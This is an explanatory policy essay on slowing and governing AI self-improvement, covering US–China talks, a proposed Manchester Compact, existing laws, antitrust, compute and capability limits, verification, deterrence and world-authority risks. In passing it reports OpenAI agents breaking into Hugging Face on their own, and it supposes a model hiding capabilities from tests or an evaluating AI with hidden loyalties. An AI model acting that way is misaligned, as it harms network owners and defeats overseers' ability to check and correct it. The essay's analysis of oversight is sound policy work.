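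Even so, the channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network on their own, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might suspect an attack by the US government. A quick explanation through the channel could help if they believed it, but the channel doesn't limit either country's AI.

Trump and Xi reached a further understanding when they met in China in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but the US broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed a much narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing.

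The word "involved" could also cover an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds, even if the machine has effectively made the choice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions must stay with people. Neither country has described a way to check what happens in the other's command posts. The understanding also does not cover companies that use AI to build better AI.

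Britain, which did not sign the September call, now wants its own agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to accept the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check them. AI should also be kept from bad actors.

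Burnham was responding partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham hopes the G20, a group of large economies, will sign a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. That would bring in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. But the summit is almost a year away, and if METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is right, the company will by then have made further progress that would have taken nearly two years at its old pace. Burnham has offered other countries the institute's help in the meantime, and the institute plans to publish proposals for international standards before the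 G20 meets in Miami.

### Laws already in force

A few laws bind frontier developers. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public.

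These laws mainly cover disclosure and products on the market. None sets a general limit on how quickly a company may use AI to improve AI internally, although California's law requires developers to report on risks from their internal use of models. The size of the penalties also matters, since a $1 million fine is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised on the stock market.

### How the steps compare

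| Step | Whom it binds | What it limits | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| Promise of embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own word | What they can hide from outsiders | The evaluators | None |
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | Some training and use of its strongest models | OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic | Pretraining of one model | Anthropic | None |
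| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Development without controls, but not its speed | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees | None |
| Call by 20 countries and the European Commission | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| Understanding on military decisions | The United States and China, informally | Military decisions without people | Nobody | None |
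| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Nobody yet | Not settled | Independent experts, in Burnham's plan | Not settled |
| EU and California laws | Developers within their reach | Mainly secrecy and, in the EU, unsafe products | Public authorities | Fines and, in the EU, withdrawal of a model |

Since July, companies have slowed down only by their own individual decisions. Joint commitments by companies or governments have not limited the speed of development. This is to be expected if each fears falling behind, because auditors and hotlines barely reduce a competitor's lead.

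These steps still have value. The United States and the Soviet Union also started small, with a hotline, and agreed to inspected cuts to their missiles 24 years later. Embedded evaluators and outside auditors could gain experience that a stricter agreement would need, though developers may have less than 24 years to reach one.

### Opposition to slowing down

The US government is the most powerful opponent of binding limits. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, and that such rules would destroy the technology's potential. He accepts that AI has "some bad elements" and needs watching, but considers it "almost completely good". In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world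 is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

A serious argument against limits is that they would sacrifice large benefits and help China catch up. Amodei agrees with part of it. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he argues that the United States would lose little of its strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to somewhat fast. That depends on the size of the US lead over Chinese models, which he puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A lead that small leaves room for a few short delays, but a long slowdown would need China's participation.

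The US president mostly relies on AI companies to check themselves. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball concludes from the accord that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The government has little capacity to do the checking itself. The Associated Press reports that the US centre for testing AI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

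China has not agreed to slow down either. A joint slowdown could preserve the American lead, so China has reason to be wary, as the Soviet Union was of the Baruch Plan. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. American officials may see these as two separate policies, but Chinese officials could reasonably see both as a rival's efforts to hold China back.

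Some people in the industry doubt that the danger justifies any slowdown. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed Geoffrey Hinton's 10% estimate as unscientific but still signed the White House accord. His signature is consistent with his view because the accord includes no commitment by developers to train fewer models or buy fewer of Nvidia's chips.

Other critics distrust the people who call for restraint. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, meaning that it was using fear to win rules that would protect it from competitors. UA.News reports that the accusation gained force in October 2026, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies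 that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public.

Anthropic could benefit from regulation and still be right about the danger. Amodei says the rules should apply only to frontier companies. That would exempt small firms, but a new challenger would face the rules as soon as it reached the frontier. A delay that Anthropic imposes on itself is harder to explain as an attack on competitors, who are free to continue.

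### Competition law

Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal obstacle. Since 1890, American law has prohibited agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival developers agreed to hold back better models, a court might treat this as a cartel that limits supply, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

A good motive may not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. AI developers could argue that their case is different, but few would want to test that argument in court.

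Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. Both can be right, because the law restricts joint decisions much more than independent ones. Anthropic, for example, did not need permission to delay its own model. Companies can also usually develop safety standards together, as the signatories of the accord plan to do. An agreement about when to train or release the next model would be much riskier legally.

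Governments can remove this obstacle. In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to give competing companies some protection from competition law while they coordinated the supply of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials wanted those companies to work together, but AI companies planning a joint slowdown would need similar help from an administration that has promised not to stifle the technology.

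## What would an agreement that works have to contain?

An agreement on self-improving AI would have to settle what its members may not do, how they can check on one another, who makes decisions, how to treat non-members, and what happens if a member breaks the rules. The main proposals all aim to keep people in control, but they would restrict very different things.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In a November essay, he added five principles for a US law. A few hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people.

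The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, goes much further. It has drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, and MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) accepts that the halt could last decades. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence instead. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate the others through AI, and hope the threat of sabotage will stop every state from trying.

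| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman | MIRI | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Using a new model to build the next, and capability without matching safeguards | How far AI exceeds people | Large training runs and some AI research | One state's bid for dominance |
| Checks | Evaluators inside companies, and official or licensed testers | Developers show that their safeguards are adequate | Monitoring of chips, and inspections | Mostly spying |
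| Decisions | A US agency | Not settled | Member states, probably led by the US and China | Each state for itself |
| Outsiders | Keep advanced chips from China, but talk about safety | Not settled | Rewards for joining and pressure on those who refuse | Keep chips and models from terrorists and rogue states |
| Breach | The agency blocks training or use | Not settled | Members enforce the treaty | Sabotage |

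Christiano's third Hinton Lecture covers transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance they would need to slow down more sharply later.

### Limits on compute

Compute is the easiest thing to limit because a developer can estimate how much a training run will need before it starts. It is usually measured in arithmetic operations. MIRI's draft would forbid runs above 10^24 operations, a small fraction of what training a frontier model takes. It would also require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia chip) or their equivalent.

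These two numbers fit together. An H100 manages roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so 16 chips running all year perform:

16 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips would therefore need about five years to reach the forbidden level.

Better algorithms weaken this protection. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years a fixed limit allows models that once needed nine times as much compute. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is close to that rate. The last column below shows how many chips could go unmonitored if a model of the original strength still had to take five years to train.

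| Years after the agreement | Strength of model a fixed limit permits, in original compute | Chips that could go unmonitored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times the limit | 16 |
| 1 | 3 times | About 5 |
| 2 | 9 times | About 2 |
| 3 | 27 times | Fewer than 1 |

If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, the world would reach the situation in the bottom row after 18 months. Governments would then have to monitor single chips, and soon the graphics cards in gaming computers. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would slow this down. But a new algorithm can fit in an email, so a ban on such research is much harder to check than a limit on large data centres.

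### Limits on capability

Dario Amodei would rather limit capability than compute, according to UA.News. Under his proposal, an agency would set thresholds and could stop a company from training or using a model that passed a threshold without matching safeguards. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an Anthropic framework that would start with compute thresholds, review them at least once a year and eventually replace them with capability thresholds.

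Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, and a capable model may recognize a test and hide what it can do. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which projects deserve attention, and capability for deciding what those projects may do next.

OpenAI proposes a series of thresholds, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. For the first, it would have to show mainly that people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* word fragments that actually came next, then:

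Perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

Perplexity takes little computation to measure and changes smoothly as models improve, but it is a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted text better than humans did. A model's perplexity score also depends on the text and on how a company splits it into fragments, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. Better tools can also make an agent much more dangerous without improving its text prediction. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026),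 Altman himself calls the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

### A wait before AI may build the next AI

Amodei's most specific limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model may help improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* contrasts this with the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted for itself. The agency could extend the wait, and safety work would have a narrow exemption.

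Making every new model wait before it can work on its successor would prevent the most extreme form of runaway, in which the time capability takes to double shrinks almost to zero. With a 90-day wait, at most about four generations a year could each help build the next. The maximum would be six with a 60-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait.

These figures don't measure how much better each generation may be, and the previous model can continue doing research during the wait. Continuous updating is also a problem, because each update might be too small to count as a big improvement. Cursor releases a new version of Composer about every five hours. An agency would have to compare each version with the last one it had reviewed, rather than with the one immediately before it.

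Dean Ball opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. He argues on his blog, Hyperdimensional, that a ban would hold back medicine, new materials and economic growth. It could also make AI less safe, because developers use AI to watch their agents, find security flaws and study alignment. He does support embedded evaluators, audits and public reports of incidents.

His objection has little force against Amodei's wait, since a new model could help design medicines on its first day. It is much stronger against a long halt or an immediate limit on recursive self-improvement. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), by the policy director at the Future of Life Institute, demands that governments press companies to accept such a limit until research has made self-improvement safe. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, in Common Dreams, reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator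 Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

If better AI would save a million lives a year (an invented figure), a single 90-day delay would lead to about 250,000 deaths and a ten-year halt to 10 million. With roughly 8 billion people alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk of human extinction by just over 0.003 percentage points. The halt would have to lower it by about 0.125 points. Anyone who puts that risk at several percent could easily accept either restriction, provided it made people safer. Ball doubts that a broad restriction would, so disagreement about its effect on safety matters more than the exact value of the lost medicines.

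### What chips, power and people can reveal

Inspectors could begin with the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Governments could therefore record new chips at the factory and require owners to report where the chips go.

A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded question and times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is no more than 300 km away. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer.

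Electricity use helps to find large undeclared data centres. With cooling, 100,000 H100 chips draw about 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, and satellites can spot the power lines and cooling equipment. Sixteen chips draw only about 20 kilowatts, which an office building could hide. A power meter also can't reliably show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

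For that, inspectors need records of the work. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model's weights during training. The developer later hands over the data and code it claims to have used, and inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen stretches to see whether they get the same weights. If 1% of the records were false and inspectors could recognize a false one, checking 300 at random would expose the fraud with a probability of:

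1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95, or about 95%

The same sample size would be enough for a much larger data centre, but sampling can't detect chips that inspectors don't know exist. To protect trade secrets, the rerun could take place on the developer's premises, on a computer that both sides have examined and that reports only whether the results match.

Embedded evaluators could notice things that chips don't record, such as managers telling staff to ignore a waiting period. Amodei says evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

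Whistleblowers could reveal a secret project that inspectors never visit. If 200 people know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 87%. Real secrets can last much longer than this suggests. The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons program, in the early 1970s, and the first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain only in 1989. AI would also reduce the number of potential whistleblowers by doing their jobs. If 20 people knew instead of 200, the chance would fall to about 18%.

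Most of these checks would not cover freely downloadable models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. People can then make the model more useful without a large training run by giving it better tools, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. They can also train a smaller model on a stronger one's answers (distillation). An agreement would therefore have to require tests before a developer publishes the weights. This requirement also has a drawback, because open models let outsiders study AI and keep a few companies from controlling all of it.

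Some of these tools will take years to develop. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and wants national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together. Governments could do this before agreeing on any limit, in line with Christiano's advice to slow down until the brakes work.

### Who decides, and who writes the rules?

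Amodei wants a government agency, working with licensed testers, to apply the limits in the United States. States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed the rules. A frontier developer's blueprint from June 2026 would also strengthen the government's testing centre and have it measure recursive self-improvement. But it would copy existing state laws into federal law and stop states from going further, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A single national rule is simpler to follow, but states could not strengthen it if it proved too weak.

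Many critics object to the people making these proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself. David Sacks, by contrast, worries about government rules and alleges regulatory capture.

Regulatory capture can happen without bad intentions, because large companies can more easily afford to comply with almost any rule. Compliance costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in sales, but 4% from one with $500 million. Some bills therefore exempt developers with annual revenue below $500 million, though Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded company could train a powerful model before selling anything. Capability is harder to measure,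 but a threshold based on it would exempt small companies only as long as their models were harmless.

The choice of evaluators matters as much as the threshold. Anthropic's framework would rate evaluators and assign them to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) provides good evidence for this idea from another industry. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report illegal pollution as legal, and the plants then polluted less. Evaluating AI is harder than measuring pollution, so the effect might be smaller.

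An international agreement would also need a body that its members trust. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks on the scale Amodei describes require more than an alliance of democracies. It recommends a body linked to the United Nations with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) supports a lighter Global Compact, with shared definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and a collective response. Governments could sign this sooner, but without checks it might achieve little more than existing accords.

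### Rivals outside the agreement

Amodei's proposals include restricting China's access to advanced chips, blocking shipments of chipmaking equipment, ending China's remote access to data centres, and taking stronger action against theft and distillation, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told US senators that access to chips and the tools to make them was the most significant factor they could control.

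These measures give the United States time for a slowdown, but they could make a later agreement with China harder. A country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, and factories outside the present supply chain would be harder to monitor. Anthropic has recognized that a pause would need China's participation. Fudan University's analysis of the company's June report emphasizes that any pause would have to be verifiable and include both countries.

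The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries civilian nuclear energy in return for inspections. An AI agreement could similarly offer chips, or access to the best approved models, to countries that let inspectors see how they use them. MIRI also wants inducements for countries to join. A country might take the chips, build up its industry and then expel the inspectors, so members would do better to supply the chips in stages.

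### Responding to a breach

A fine deters cheating only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. If a company could gain $10 billion by skipping a safeguard and had a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion. An order to stop using the model may work better because it removes the gain, but it has to come before the company uses the model to build something stronger or somebody copies the weights.

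States are harder to punish than companies. Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses, from spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the major powers are already in this position.

This approach needs no trust and no treaty, but it requires a state to recognize the right target. Imagine that one large AI project in 20 is a bid for dominance. Intelligence services correctly raise the alarm about 90% of such bids, but also about 10% of ordinary projects. The chance that an alarm is correct is:

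(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32, or about 32%

Two out of three attacks would then hit an ordinary project, possibly one belonging to a nuclear power. Inspections could greatly reduce false alarms, so deterrence would work better alongside an agreement than in place of one.

MIRI thinks deterrence would fail because too many powerful people are captivated by the promise of winning. It compares its treaty to a military coalition, whose members defeat a threat rather than deter it. The comparison explains why states might accept great expense, but one of MIRI's own examples is the alliance between China's Nationalists and Communists, who were soon fighting each other again. MIRI also accepts that AI is not an external enemy in the usual sense.

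### The danger of a world authority

A body able to stop every dangerous AI project could become dangerous itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The objection is stronger against a worldwide authority, because nobody could move out of its reach.

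The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) gives the best-known argument for taking that risk. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, for example, survival might require extremely effective policing and strong global government. His most extreme illustration is a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. Bostrom does not recommend introducing it now, and he acknowledges that such powers could themselves lead to a lasting tyranny.

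Immanuel Kant warned against a universal state in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He believed laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a single world power would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states that would keep the peace without ruling its members.

AI strengthens Kant's warning that a world government would become despotic, but weakens his prediction that it would then collapse. A government that could replace soldiers, police and informers with obedient machines might be able to enforce its laws everywhere. Fear of a permanent tyranny is therefore a serious reason to reject some designs, even for people who share Bostrom's view of the danger.

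The less compute a dangerous system needs, the more surveillance an authority needs to prevent one. While such a system takes thousands of chips, inspectors need to watch only data centres and chip factories. If better algorithms reduce that to one chip, enforcing compute limits will require something much closer to Bostrom's collar. Because enforcement would become more intrusive every year, governments would have to use the treaty's early years to find better ways of making AI safe.

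The proposals divide power differently. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it with rival countries, which avoids a world ruler but raises the risk of war. Amodei's plan spreads it among a federal agency, independent evaluators, the states and the courts, though all within one country. MIRI's draft keeps governments separate but gives the United States and China leading roles, and MIRI accepts that this plan creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. An international inspectorate that reports violations but leaves punishment to its members would be closer to Kant's federation. It would be safer still if it were barred from building powerful AI and if its mandate expired unless members renewed it.

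Voting rules can also limit abuse. For example, three independent bodies might each have a 10% chance of failing to stop a dangerous project and a 10% chance of wrongly stopping a safe one.

| Votes needed to stop a project | Dangerous project continues | Safe project has to stop |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% |

A short stop does less harm than a catastrophe, so one vote might be enough to halt a project for two weeks, and two votes to extend the halt. The figures assume that the bodies judge independently. If all three relied on the same AI to examine the project, one fault or hidden loyalty in that AI could mislead all of them, so each would need its own experts and tools.
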